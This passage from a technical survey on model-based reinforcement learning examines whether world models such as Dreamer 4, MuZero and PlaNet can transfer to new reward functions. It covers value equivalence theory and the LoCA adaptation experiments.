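Hafner and colleagues took two precautions to keep the tasks from distorting the world model's predictions. First, the parts of the network that handle the task can read the world model's state, but the world model can't read the task label. Otherwise, it might learn to predict a diamond because the task is to find one, rather than because of what the agent does. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026), which reproduces Dreamer 4, uses the same one-way design. Second, they computed the world model's prediction loss on an even sample of all the recordings, since extra examples of success would make its predictions too optimistic.

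The separation is still incomplete because, in the second phase, the network that predicts video also learns to predict rewards and imitate players. The 20 tasks can therefore influence its latent state, although their labels can't.

Hafner and colleagues tested the agent in 1,000 hour-long episodes, each in a new world. The agent received its tasks in a fixed order that led towards a diamond. The table shows how often it obtained three of the items along the way, before and after training in imagination.

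| Item | After imitation only | After training in imagination |
|---|---|---|
| Stone pickaxe | 89.4% | 90.1% |
| Iron pickaxe | 16.9% | 29.0% |
| Diamond | 0.0% | 0.7% |

Dreamer 4 found only seven diamonds in 1,000 episodes, but finding one takes a long chain of tasks, and no earlier agent had done it without practising in the game. The larger gain on the iron pickaxe is better evidence that a policy can improve inside its world model. DreamerV3 had found diamonds in 0.4 per cent of episodes, but only after 100 million steps in the game and with simplified crafting controls.

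Dreamer 4 is good evidence that one world model, trained first without a reward, can support policies for many goals in the same environment, which PlaNet's multi-task experiment couldn't show. It isn't strictly a reward swap, because its designers added rewards to a model that had none, and all 20 tasks were part of training, so the agent was never given a new task afterwards. The recordings also showed people completing the tasks, so the policy had examples to imitate. To add another task, a designer would have to label it in the recordings, train the reward predictor and policy on it, and run the third phase again. If the players had never done anything similar, the imitation penalty would work against the new goal.

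In the experiments, such a model also predicted the effects of actions fairly well in regions where it had been trained on video without the players' actions. Minecraft has an ordinary landscape, the Overworld, and two regions that look very different, the Nether and the End. Hafner and colleagues trained a model on video from all three but gave it the players' actions only for the Overworld. In the other two regions, it achieved 76 and 80 per cent of the improvement that comes from having all the actions, on two measures of image accuracy. But a model trained with no video of the Nether made poor predictions there.

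Even with plentiful data, some rewards would be unreliable in imagination. The model remembers only 9.6 seconds of play, and the items in its predicted inventory are sometimes unclear or change over time. This would affect rewards for returning to a place the agent left a minute ago or for holding an exact number of items.

### What to blame for poor transfer

Dreamer 4 remains the latest numbered version, but researchers have since tested reward transfer further with DreamerV3. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) trained DreamerV3 and a related agent, R2-Dreamer, on rewards the agents computed themselves, such as one for curiosity. It then gave them several reward functions for a simulated walker. When the agents received direct readings of the walker's body, their zero-shot results matched or nearly matched those of an agent trained on the task. With camera images,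 DreamerV3 transferred particularly well after training on curiosity or on entropy, a measure of variety.

Transfer was harder in Craftax, a game where the model must remember earlier events and reward depends on state in a more complicated way. In the few-shot tests, only the world model and stored experience carried over, while the actor, critic, reward predictor and continue predictor started from scratch. Since this kind of training removes the task reward from both the loss and the data, good results don't show which removal helped more.

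*DreamFormer* (2026) argues that learning the reward together with the dynamics gives the model a representation suited to one reward, and that broader models need varied recorded data as well as reward-free training. DreamerV2's ablation suggests that learning the reward specializes the representation only slightly when the model also reconstructs images. But the ablation tested only the original task, and a latent state that works well for one task could still make another hard to learn.

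### A reward that depends only on symbols

Tamassia, De Smet and Marra (2026) also hold in *Towards Zero-Shot Task Transfer with Neurosymbolic World Models* that ordinary latent states are tied to the training task, fully in agents such as MuZero and partly in Dreamer. They make the reward depend only on a few properties with a known meaning, which they call symbols, so that a designer can write a new reward by hand.

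The model is otherwise DreamerV3. A small network reads the latent state and outputs probabilities for the symbols, such as the agent's coordinates in a grid. A rule written by the designer then turns symbols into reward. The predicted reward distribution is

p(r | z, h) = Σₛ p(r | s) p(s | z, h)

where z and h are the two parts of the latent state and s is a possible setting of the symbols. If the rule gives a reward of 1 for reaching a goal cell, the expected reward is the probability that the agent is in the right column multiplied by the probability that it is in the right row. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, that comes to 0.72. To move the goal, the designer changes the two coordinates in p(r | s). The stored experience needs no new labels, and no reward predictor needs retraining.

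This works only if the symbols mean what the designer thinks they mean. An agent can learn to predict one reward with symbols that don't match the true coordinates, and a new rule would then reward the wrong places. Tamassia and colleagues therefore compared training with the true symbols for every visited state, with the true symbols only at possible goals, and with no true symbols. When the true symbols are given only at possible goals, the network may start to predict a goal location wherever the agent is, so they added a penalty for overconfident predictions.

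The experiments used five environments: a flat grid of four rooms and a three-dimensional version of it, each in two sizes, and Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. During training, the goal was always the top-right room or, in Sokoban, one fixed set of box targets. The new goal was the diagonally opposite room or, in Sokoban, targets on the opposite side. The agent earned a reward of 1 for completing the task and nothing before that.

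In the first test, the agent planned with the new rule without any further learning. It used Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible action sequences, and expanded the tree 256 times before each action. Each entry below gives the success rate over nine episodes, first when training used the true symbols everywhere and then when it used them only at possible goals. The harder levels start further from the goal or require moving more boxes.

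| Environment | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small grid | 100% / 100% | 100% / 67% | 100% / 67% |
| Large grid | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 22% / 44% |
| Small 3D rooms | 78% / 89% | 100% / 100% | 67% / 67% |
| Large 3D rooms | 89% / 44% | 11% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Sokoban | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 67% / 67% |

The agents succeeded in 75.6 and 69.6 per cent of episodes overall. The same search with a perfect simulator succeeded in 79.3 per cent, so most of the failures came from the search, not the learned model. The search, like PlaNet's, had no value function to guide it towards distant, all-or-nothing rewards.

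Training a new actor and critic in imagination largely solved this problem. The agents adapted almost immediately in all five environments when they had the true symbols everywhere. When they had symbols only at possible goals, they struggled only in the large 3D rooms. Retraining in imagination was thus a more dependable way to use the new reward than searching with it immediately, for designers with enough computing power.

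Tamassia and colleagues also tested ordinary DreamerV3 with the standard swap, in which they relabelled the experience, froze the world model, and trained a new reward predictor, continue predictor, actor and critic. The agent failed to adapt in any of the five environments. When they let the whole world model keep learning from the relabelled experience, the agent adapted only in the small grid.

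These failures suggest caution about swapping rewards in Dreamer, but they don't all have the same explanation. In the large grid and Sokoban, DreamerV3 hadn't reliably learned the original task either. In the other three environments it had, and random starting positions should have given it reasonably varied data, which suggests that the problem was the latent state or the difficulty of learning a new reward predictor from rare rewards. The agents that never received the true symbols also had to learn new predictors from relabelled experience, yet they adapted in four of the five environments. Passing the reward through a small set of symbols therefore seems to help even when nobody has specified what the symbols mean. The experiment doesn't show whether it helps by improving the latent state or by making the new reward easier to learn.

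The comparison with the fully supervised agents is less even, because those agents received the true coordinates during training and DreamerV3 didn't. The coordinates kept performance on the original tasks just as high when Tamassia and colleagues blocked the image-reconstruction gradients, whereas DreamerV3 failed badly without those gradients.

The method's main restriction is that every new reward must use the same symbols as the old one. In Sokoban, the symbols are the positions of the boxes, so a designer can choose new targets for them but can't reward the player for standing in a particular corner. In the grid, the symbols give the agent's position but not the direction it faces, so a designer can't reward facing north, even though the latent state needs that direction to predict where a step forward will lead.

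## MuZero: a model trained only to predict reward, value and policy

MuZero searches over actions, as PlaNet does, and has a learned policy and value function, as Dreamer does. But its world model predicts only the reward, the value of a state and the actions that MuZero's search will prefer, and isn't trained to reconstruct images. All three predictions depend on the task, so the original reward influences this model more than it influences PlaNet's or Dreamer's.

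*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero, which plays Go, chess and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess). AlphaZero uses the rules of the game to look ahead. MuZero matched its superhuman play without the rules by learning a model from its own games. It also set a record across 57 Atari games, with a median score of 20.4 on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is a human tester's score.

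### Three functions and their loss

The model has three parts, all neural networks:

s⁰ = h(o₁, …, oₜ)

rᵏ, sᵏ = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ)

pᵏ, vᵏ = f(sᵏ)

The representation function h turns the observations so far into a latent state. The dynamics function g takes a latent state and an action, and outputs a reward and the next latent state. The prediction function f takes a latent state and outputs a policy prior p and a value v. The superscript k counts imagined steps since the last real observation. Unlike PlaNet's model, g has no random part, so the same latent state and action always lead to the same next state.

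To train the model, MuZero takes a stretch of stored play, encodes the observations up to its start with h, and applies g five times, using the actions the agent really took. The loss compares the outputs at each step with what happened in the stored play. Leaving out a penalty on large network weights, it is

Σₖ [ ℓʳ(uₜ₊ₖ, rᵏ) + ℓᵛ(zₜ₊ₖ, vᵏ) + ℓᵖ(πₜ₊ₖ, pᵏ) ]

In the first term, u is the reward the agent received. In the second, z is the value target, which is the final result for board games and, for Atari, the discounted reward over the next few steps plus the search's estimate of the value after them. In the third, π is the policy the search produced at that step. All three functions train together on this loss.

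All three terms in MuZero's loss derive from the reward, whereas only one of the three in PlaNet's contains it. MuZero's value target adds up rewards, and its policy target comes from a search that favours actions with high predicted rewards and values. No term in MuZero's loss compares the latent state with an image or the true state of the environment, or compares the latent state g predicts with the one h computes from the next real observation.

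Schrittwieser and colleagues deliberately designed MuZero so that its latent state has "no semantics of environment state attached to it" and the agent can invent whatever internal rules lead to the most accurate planning. Like the Dreamer variants that learn without reconstruction, the model saves capacity but may drop details that a later reward depends on.

### Tree search with a policy prior

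MuZero chooses each action with Monte Carlo tree search. One round, called a simulation, works as follows:

1. Start from the current latent state and move down the tree, choosing an action at each state with the formula below, until the chosen action is one that the search hasn't tried there.
2. Apply g to get the reward and next latent state for that action, and f to get the new state's value and policy prior. Add the new state to the tree.
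3. Go back up the path and update the average value of each action on it, using the predicted rewards along the path and the discounted value of the new state.

MuZero runs 50 simulations for each search in Atari and 800 in board games. It then picks a real action at random, favouring the ones the search chose most often. The selection formula is

a = argmaxₐ [ Q(s, a) + P(s, a) · C(s) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a)) ]

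C(s) = 1.25 + log[ (N(s) + 19,653) / 19,652 ]

Here Q(s, a) is the average value the search has found for the action, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. P(s, a) is the action's probability under the policy prior. N(s, a) is the number of times the search has chosen the action in this state, and N(s) is the total for all actions in that state. C(s) stays close to 1.25 in searches of this size. The second part of the formula is a bonus that is large for actions with a high prior probability and shrinks each time the search chooses them.

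An old policy prior can keep a search from trying the correct action. Suppose the old prior gives the action "right" a probability of 0.99 and "left" 0.01. A new reward makes "right" worthless, and the designer has replaced the reward output and the value function, so Q is 0 for "right". Q also starts at 0 for "left", so the search first tries "left" when that action has the larger exploration bonus. This happens when 0.01 exceeds 0.99 / (1 + N), where N is the number of times the search has chosen "right", and it takes about 98 simulations. The 50-simulation search that MuZero uses for Atari would end before trying "left", while an 800-simulation search would try it.

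The prior also keeps illegal moves out of the tree. AlphaZero uses the rules to exclude them throughout the tree, but MuZero does so only for the move it is about to make. Deeper in the tree, it relies on the prior, which has learned to give almost no probability to actions that never occur in its data. If a designer replaced the prior with one that treated all actions alike, the search would consider illegal moves, which g was never trained on. In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) decoded latent states into pictures of the board in Gomoku, where players try to place five stones in a row. When the search put a stone on an occupied point, the decoded board became blurry.

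### What a reward swap must replace

| Part of MuZero | What trained it | After the reward swap |
|---|---|---|
| Representation function h | Old rewards, values and search policies | Unchanged |
| Dynamics function g, latent state output | Old rewards, values and search policies | Unchanged |
| Dynamics function g, reward output | Old rewards | Replaced |
| Value function | Old rewards and search values | Replaced |
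| Policy prior | Old search policies | Replaced |
| Tree search | Nothing, since it has no learned parts of its own | Unchanged |

Replacing only the reward output would achieve little. Guei and colleagues report an average tree depth of about 15 steps for a 50-simulation search in Pong, and MuZero uses the same discount factor for Atari as DreamerV3. With a steady reward, the old value function would therefore supply about 96 per cent of the discounted total, the same share as Dreamer's old critic would.

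A variant called MuZero Reanalyze reruns the search on stored play with the latest networks, which gives fresh targets for the value and policy. Schrittwieser and colleagues used it to learn from less experience, not to change the task, but a designer could also use it to swap the reward. The designer would first relabel the stored steps and train a new reward output, then rerun the searches until the new value function and policy settled. As with Dreamer, this needs no new interaction with the environment.

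That would replace every part that explicitly encodes the old goal. The representation function and the rest of the dynamics function would remain, and everything they learned came from the old reward. The theory of value equivalence describes the errors that such training allows in a model.

### Value equivalence

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, start from the calculation that a planner uses a model for. Given a policy π and any function v that assigns a number to each state, the Bellman update is

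T(π, v)(s) = E[ r(s, a) + γ v(s′) ]

where π chooses the action a and the model supplies the reward r and the next state s′. Two models are value-equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions if they give the same update for every policy and function in those sets. A planner that uses only these policies and functions can't tell the two models apart, even if they disagree about where actions lead.

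Adding policies or functions to the sets can only rule models out, and it rules out none if the addition is a combination of what the sets already contain, such as the sum of two functions. With finitely many states and actions, a limited number of policies and functions is therefore enough to rule out every model except the true one. The policies must between them cover every action in every state, and every other function must be a combination of the functions in the set.

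Grimm and colleagues also bound how much freedom remains before that point. Assume that the reward is known, and write |S| for the number of states and |A| for the number of actions. For m independent policies and k independent functions, the dimension of the set of value-equivalent models, meaning how many numbers are still free to vary, is at most

|S| ( |S||A| − mk )

In an environment with 10 states and 4 actions, with m = 4 so that the policies cover every action, the bound is 360 for one function, 200 for five and 0 for ten. There are 40 state-action pairs, and the model has to give the probabilities of 10 next states for each. Each function adds one equation per pair, so ten independent functions determine all ten probabilities.

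The bound is loose at the start. Because each set of probabilities must add up to 1, the model has only 360 free numbers before anyone imposes a condition, so the bound for one function excludes nothing. (In fact, one function that isn't constant already reduces the number to 320 or fewer.)

With one fixed reward, a model might need to give correct updates for only a few value functions. But any function v is the value function of a given policy under some reward, namely r(s) = v(s) − γ E[v(s′)]. If the reward can be swapped for any other, a value-equivalent model must therefore give correct updates for every function, and only the full, true model of the environment does.

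This conclusion applies to exact values. An agent can plan well despite small errors, so a goal-neutral model can be approximate, but it can't leave out a feature that some future reward depends on.

### Proper value equivalence

One objection is that a planner needs correct values for policies, not correct updates for arbitrary functions. *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) develops this weaker requirement. A model is proper value-equivalent for a set of policies if each policy in the set has the same value in the model as in the environment.

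This leaves much more freedom, because many different models can pass even if the set contains every possible policy. All of them are good enough to plan with, since Grimm and colleagues prove that if a model gets the value of every deterministic policy right, the best policy in the model is also the best policy in the environment. In their example, an agent moves through a small grid of four rooms and can't move diagonally. In one proper value-equivalent model of this grid, the agent often moved diagonally, but the errors balanced out, so every policy still had its correct value.

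The guarantee holds only for the reward that defined the values. If a model had to get the values right for every reward, the extra freedom would vanish. For one policy, let P be the table of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state, and r the list of rewards. The values are then

v = (I − γP)⁻¹ r

where I is the identity matrix. If a model with a different table gave the same v for every r, the two inverse matrices would be equal, and so would the two tables. Repeating this for policies that cover every action recovers all the transitions. The values are linear in r, so in an environment with ten states, ten independent rewards are enough.

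Grimm and colleagues apply the theory to a simplified version of MuZero's loss that omits the policy term. They show that, under a mild smoothness assumption, reducing this loss also reduces an upper bound on the error in proper value equivalence, but only for the agent's current policy. The guarantee about planning requires proper value equivalence for all deterministic policies. If one is left out, the guarantee can fail, because that policy might be the best one and the model might undervalue it.

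Matching the values of one policy constrains a model very little. In the example with 10 states and 4 actions, it imposes ten equations, one for each state, on 360 free numbers. Grimm and colleagues tried to constrain the model more by storing MuZero's past policies and training the model on their values too, which slightly improved MuZero's median score on the 57 Atari games. This training covers more of the policies the agent used while learning the old task, but a new task may require a policy it never used.

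### A position and a lamp

The third proposition in *Proper Value Equivalence* applies when each state consists of two parts, x and y, and the value of every policy in the set depends only on x. A proper value-equivalent model can then give y any dynamics.

For example, a robot might move around a room with a lamp and a switch. The state consists of the robot's position and whether the lamp is on. The reward depends only on position, and the policies in the set choose actions by position alone. A model could predict the robot's movements perfectly but keep the lamp unchanged, even when the robot presses the switch. Every policy in the set has the same value in this model as in the real room, so it is a proper value-equivalent model. Grimm and colleagues prove their proposition with a very similar model, in which y takes the same fixed value after every step.

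The designer then changes the reward to 1 for each step that begins with the lamp on, with a discount factor of 0.9. The robot is standing at the switch and the lamp is off. Pressing the switch earns nothing on this step and 1 on every later step, so it is worth

0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + … = 0.9 / (1 − 0.9) = 9

In the model, choosing the switch has a value of 0 because the lamp stays off. Every other action also has a value of 0, so the search has no basis for preferring the switch. Searching deeper doesn't help, because the lamp is off in every state the search can reach.

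The model in this example still records whether the lamp is on, but a latent state trained only on the old reward may not. If the lamp was on in 30 per cent of the stored steps, the training data for a new reward predictor would label the same latent states sometimes 0 and sometimes 1. Its best prediction would be 0.3 everywhere, and every plan would appear to be worth 3. The stored images still show the lamp, so the designer could retrain the representation and dynamics functions on the new labels, but that means learning a new model from old data instead of keeping the old one.

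The assumption that the policies ignore the lamp is necessary. The value of a policy that walked to the goal only when the lamp was on would depend on the lamp, and the model would get it wrong. If such policies were included, the model would have to learn what the switch does. But an agent that earns reward only for its position has no reason to behave that way.

The example is consistent with the proof by Letcher and colleagues that, in a deterministic environment with finitely many states, the values for almost any one reward are enough to recover the dynamics. "Almost any" excludes rewards that depend on only part of the state. Such rewards are rare among rewards picked at random, but people often write them because most tasks involve only a few features of the environment.

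Predicting reward can also be enough to learn the whole state. In *Cost-Driven Representation Learning for Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study a MuZero-style method in a classic control problem, where the state changes linearly, the noise is normally distributed, and the agent minimizes a quadratic cost instead of maximizing a reward. They prove that with enough data, learning to predict the total cost over several steps recovers the full state, up to a change of coordinates such as a rotation. This requires every part of the state to eventually affect the cost. A cost on position alone can meet this condition in a moving system, because velocity changes later positions. The lamp in the example fails the condition because it never affects the reward.

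Their proof also assumes that the agent collects its data with random actions. MuZero mostly collects data by pursuing its task, so it could miss parts of the environment even when the reward depends on all of them.

### What MuZero's latent states contain

A value-equivalent model may leave out information about the environment, but a network can learn more than its loss requires. In *Visualizing MuZero Models*, de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues (2021) trained MuZero to drive an underpowered car out of a valley. The true state in this task consists of the car's position and velocity. They used a latent state of four numbers and plotted how it represented the true states. MuZero had largely recovered the two-dimensional state space, although it was not trained to do so.

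The old reward still distorted the latent space. Some states that are close in position and velocity have very different values, because the car needs a long run-up to get from one to the other. These states were far apart in the latent space, which could help with the old task but hinder a new one if a new reward predictor has to treat them alike. The environment is also an easy case, since both position and velocity affect how soon the car gets out and it contains nothing like the lamp.

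de Vries and colleagues found a second problem, which matters more for a reward swap. They encoded each real observation along a successful drive with h, then encoded only the first and predicted the rest with g. The two paths should coincide, but they ended up in different regions of the latent space. No term in MuZero's loss holds them together. Tian, Zhang and colleagues identify a similar weakness in theory. Costs can stay the same when the latent state rotates, so a dynamics function that learns by predicting costs one step ahead may use different coordinates from the encoder. They suggest training on predictions several steps ahead or aligning the coordinates explicitly.

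A new reward predictor trained only on encoded observations could therefore work on those states but fail inside the search, where almost every state comes from g. Training it on predicted states as well would be safer. A designer could run g along the stored actions and label each predicted state with the new reward for that step.

Guei and colleagues studied larger games: Go on a 9-by-9 board, Gomoku, and the Atari games Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong. They trained MuZero with an added decoder that reconstructs the observation from the latent state. The decoded boards were accurate for familiar positions, but the decoded Atari images had errors, such as a missing ball in Breakout. In all five games, the reconstructions were worse for states from early in training, which the final agent no longer visited.

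This is limited evidence about ordinary MuZero, because the decoder's loss also trained the latent state and so encouraged it to keep visual detail, which the original's training doesn't do. The latent state may also still encode the ball when the decoded picture omits it. Drawing so small an object barely reduces the decoder's loss, and an agent that plays Breakout well presumably tracks the ball somehow.

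Errors also grew as g predicted further ahead. In the board games, the decoded positions stayed close to the real ones even after long sequences. In Atari, the decoded frames stayed close for about five steps, which is how far ahead MuZero predicts in training, and then grew less accurate.

Yet the agents played well, and Guei and colleagues explain this partly by averaging. The search scores an action by the average value of many states below it. In Go, some of these values were too high and others too low, so the average was much more accurate than a single value. In Pong, averaging made little difference, which suggests that the errors mostly went in the same direction. The errors that a reward swap exposes could well do the same. In the lamp example, every value is too low for the same reason, so averaging doesn't correct the error.

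Good play on the original task is therefore poor evidence of what a latent state contains. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) concludes that latent states built for prediction need different tests from those built for decisions. Its example is MuZero, which succeeds at control while discarding detail from its observations.

### How the model does on other behaviour

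In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) tested how well MuZero's model predicts the results of behaviour other than MuZero's own. They trained 30 agents to balance a pole on a cart (Cart Pole), 30 to land a spacecraft (Lunar Lander) and 20 to play Breakout. To measure error, they took a sequence of actions and compared the discounted reward it earned with the model's prediction.

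Even for the agent's own behaviour, the prediction error grew with the number of steps. Predictions one or two steps ahead were nearly perfect, but they were clearly worse by the end of the range used in training (ten steps in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, five in Breakout). MuZero's model is therefore not fully value-equivalent even for the policy that collected its data.

He and colleagues then ranked every short sequence of actions by how likely the agent was to choose it. The less likely a sequence was, the larger the model's error, in all three environments and throughout training. In another test, they used the model from one point in training to evaluate the same agent's policy from another point. Each model was most accurate for the policy from the same point in training. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models were badly wrong about the better policies the agent learned later.

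In their last experiment, they tested search with the model alone by replacing the value function with random sequences of actions inside the model. They ran the search both with the learned policy prior and with a uniform prior, which treats all actions alike.

| Environment | Search with a uniform prior | Search with the learned prior |
|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | Works to some extent, but far worse than with the true model | Better than the prior alone, given enough simulations |
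| Lunar Lander | Fails completely | Better than the prior alone, given enough simulations |
| Breakout | Fails completely | No better than the prior alone |

He et al. conclude that the prior both speeds up the search and keeps it among actions for which the model is accurate. They checked this in Cart Pole early in training, where the model's errors were smaller on the action sequences searched with the learned prior than on those searched with the uniform one. The explanation fits Breakout less well. Removing the prior there hurt the search about as much with the true model as with the learned one, so model error can't be the whole cause.

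None of these experiments changed the reward, so their implications for reward swaps are inferred. A new reward usually requires actions that were unlikely under the old one, and the model is least accurate for those actions. The old prior would hold the search close to the old behaviour. Without it, the search would move into sequences that the model predicts badly. A new prior trained by searching inside the same model would also learn from those bad predictions. New experience could correct the predictions, but the swap would then be few-shot.

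The inference may fail if the new goal needs much the same movements as the old one, because the model may already be accurate for those movements. The error measure also includes predictions of the old reward, and a model could get that reward wrong in unfamiliar states but still track the spacecraft's position, for example. The LoCA experiments test MuZero directly on a reward that changes in one part of the environment. He et al. also warn that their results may not hold for agents trained with additional losses, which are one way to repair the model.

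### Where MuZero's skill is stored

The more of MuZero's skill its value function and prior hold, the more a designer loses by replacing them. In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) measured how much skill they hold on eight tasks, including Go, two Atari games, Sokoban and three simulated control tasks. They limited where the agent could use its full search and recorded the median score, scaled so that an untrained policy scores 0 and full MuZero scores 100.

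| Where the agent uses full search | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere (training targets come from looking one step ahead) | 46.7 |
| To compute training targets | 68.5 |
| To choose actions during training | 66.7 |
| For both purposes during training | 90.3 |
| For both purposes during training, and when tested | 100 |

Search helps mostly during training, when the policy prior and value function learn from its results. A trained agent can usually do nearly as well by following the prior alone, though in the results above, search at test time was still important in Go and in one control task. A separate comparison, which left out Go, found a gap of only 7.4 points between full MuZero and agents that didn't search at all. Schrittwieser and colleagues also found that MuZero plays Atari well with a single simulation, which means following the prior. A reward swap discards what the prior and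 value function have learned, so search then has to do far more than it normally does in MuZero.

Hamrick and colleagues also tested search without the prior, by replacing tree search with breadth-first search, which tries all actions in order. Performance collapsed, even when they gave the search the true simulator in place of the learned model. In Sokoban, which has five actions, trying each action once and picking the one with the highest value did much worse than following the prior without any search. With the true simulator, the remaining source of error was the value function, which had learned from states the agent usually visits and was unreliable after actions the agent rarely takes. So even with a perfect world model and an unchanged reward, a designer couldn't keep the old value function and drop the old prior.

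They also tested whether search helps in unfamiliar surroundings by training agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes of a simplified Pac-Man game and then having them play in new mazes. With the learned model, more search helped very slightly up to 125 simulations, but beyond that scores dropped sharply. Searching with the true simulator gave somewhat better scores, but they levelled off far below the scores an agent could reach by training on the new mazes. This test changed the environment rather than the reward, but a new reward can also lead an agent to states where its value function and prior are untrained.

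Much longer searches clearly helped only on the original task with a very accurate model. In Go, Schrittwieser and colleagues let a trained MuZero search for up to 100 times as long as it had in training, and it performed as well as the same search using the real rules. In Atari, the gains stopped at about 100 simulations. Hamrick and colleagues suggest that extra computation may often be better used for further training on stored data than for longer searches. The case for further training is stronger after a reward swap, because the new value function and prior start untrained.

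## Changing the reward in one place: the LoCA experiments

The Local Change Adaptation (LoCA) test changes the reward in one small part of an environment, lets an agent experience only that part, and measures whether its behaviour then changes everywhere else. Researchers have run it on MuZero, PlaNet and DreamerV2, and none adapted fully without modification. The agent has to learn the new reward from experience, and no signal marks the change, so LoCA isn't quite a reward swap, in which the agent would be given the new reward function.

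### From neuroscience to machine learning

Neuroscientists commonly distinguish two decision-making systems in people and animals. A habitual system repeats actions that led to reward, while a deliberative system works out where each available action would lead. The two can produce the same behaviour on an unchanging task, so telling them apart takes a specially designed experiment. In a two-step task that Daw and colleagues introduced in 2011, a person's first choice usually leads to one of two situations and occasionally to the other, and a second choice there may earn a reward. Suppose the left option leads, unusually, to the situation that normally follows the right option, and the person earns a reward there. A person acting from habit would tend to choose left again, while someone using a model of the task would choose right, because it leads to that situation more often.

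In *The LoCA Regret*, van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020) applied the same idea to artificial agents. Researchers usually judge agents with world models by how quickly they learn a single task. Van Seijen and colleagues object that this measure doesn't separate the benefit of a model from those of better exploration and internal representations, and that it misses the main advantage of a model, that an agent can reuse it for another task.

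### Three phases and a regret score

A LoCA environment has two end states, T1 and T2, on opposite sides. In task A, the agent gets a reward of 4 for reaching T1 and 2 for reaching T2. In task B, the reward for T1 drops to 1 and the reward for T2 stays at 2. Every other reward is 0, and actions have the same effects in both tasks. A one-way passage surrounds T1, so an agent that starts inside this zone can't leave it or observe the rest of the environment.

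The discount factor is close to 1, so going to the end with the larger reward is worthwhile even when it is far away. With a discount factor of 0.97, T2 has a value of 2 × 0.97⁹ = 1.52 for an agent ten steps from both ends. T1 has a value of 3.04 in task A and 0.76 in task B. The best direction therefore reverses between the tasks, although the only change is to the reward at T1, ten steps away.

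The experiment has three phases:

1. The agent trains on task A, starting from anywhere, until everything it learns has settled.
2. The reward changes to task B, and every episode starts inside the zone around T1. The agent keeps collecting 1 where it used to collect 4.
3. The agent continues with task B but can again start from anywhere.

During the third phase, the experimenters regularly pause training and start the agent roughly halfway between the two ends. They record the fraction f of these trials in which it reaches T2 within a time limit. The LoCA regret is

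Σᵢ (1 − fᵢ) Δ

where Δ is the number of training steps between evaluations. If evaluations come every 500 steps and the fractions are 0, 0.5 and then always 1, the regret is 500 + 250 = 750. An ideal planner scores 0. It knows from the first phase how to reach T2 and what T2 pays, and from the second phase that T1 now pays less.

### Models small enough to store in a table

Van Seijen and colleagues first used a 25-by-4 grid, where an agent can store its model as a table instead of a neural network. The table below gives regrets in thousands of steps for agents that learned task B from scratch, then for agents that went through the first two phases.

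| Method | From scratch | LoCA regret |
|---|---|---|
| Learned model with value iteration | 7.29 | 0 |
| The same, with five times as many states | 32.98 | 0 |
| Learned model, updating only the current state's value | 10.25 | 1.72 |
| Sarsa (no model) | 30.09 | 14.92 |
| Q-learning (no model) | 68.25 | 39.52 |

Value iteration solves the Bellman equation by repeatedly updating the values of all states. The extra states in the second row come from a random variable that affects neither movement nor reward, which imitates a poor representation. When learning from scratch, this agent does slightly worse than Sarsa, so the usual measure would not show that only one of them plans, but their LoCA regrets differ clearly.

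A further experiment on the same grid compared models that predict one, two or five steps ahead.

| Steps predicted at once | From scratch | LoCA regret |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.98 | 1.68 |
| 2 | 40.25 | 24.87 |
| 5 | 34.51 | 34.77 |

Predicting further ahead helps on a single task but prevents adaptation. The five-step model takes only the first action, and the other four come from whatever policy the agent followed while the model was learning. After the first phase, that policy takes the agent to T1. If T1 is on the left, the model predicts that "left" moves the agent five cells to the left and that "right" moves it three cells to the left, because the old policy turns the agent round after the first step. No action appears to lead towards T2. Successor features failed in the corridor for the same reason.

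With the five-step model, the LoCA regret is about the same as the regret of an agent trained from scratch, so the earlier training didn't help. A designer who kept such a model after changing the reward would also keep part of the old policy.

### MuZero on Mountain Car

The next test used Mountain Car, the task of driving an underpowered car out of a valley. T1 is the top of the hill, and T2 is the bottom of the valley with the car almost at rest. Near the top, every action pushes the car to the right, which serves as the one-way passage.

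MuZero's best LoCA regret was 2.24, against 7.30 for Sarsa. When trained from scratch with the same settings, MuZero did worse than Sarsa, at 15.21 against 12.55. So MuZero carried over something useful from its earlier training, but even on this very simple task it did not reach the 0 that an ideal planner would score.

MuZero's LoCA regret depended heavily on how much random noise van Seijen and colleagues mixed into the policy prior at the start of each search. The regret was 5.93 with a noise fraction of 0.1, 2.24 with 0.2 and 4.35 with 0.4. From 0.6 upwards, MuZero no longer found the right policy. The improvement from 0.1 to 0.2 is consistent with the old prior keeping the search away from the new goal. Doubling the number of simulations from 50 to 100 made little difference. Training the model on five-step sequences instead of three-step ones helped MuZero learn from scratch but didn't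 lower its LoCA regret.

PlaNet couldn't solve Mountain Car, so it has no LoCA regret value there. The car needs 80 to 120 steps to reach either end, whereas the sparse-reward tasks PlaNet had solved took 10 to 15. The failure is evidence about PlaNet's short horizon, not about how it handles a changed reward.

### PlaNet and DreamerV2 on a reaching task

Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022) simplified the test in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*. In each phase, they compare the agent's average return with the best possible return. They consider an agent adaptive if it comes close to the best return in both the first and second phases. If it fails in the first phase, they draw no conclusion about its adaptivity.

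This moves the decisive measurement to the second phase, when the agent still sees only the zone around T1. In the third phase the agent sees the whole environment again, and almost any learning algorithm will eventually adjust, with or without a model. Wan and colleagues therefore argue that a regret above zero shows that an agent failed to adapt but gives little information about how close it came. By that argument, MuZero's regret of 2.24 shows that it failed to adapt, and its lead over Sarsa doesn't measure how well it plans.

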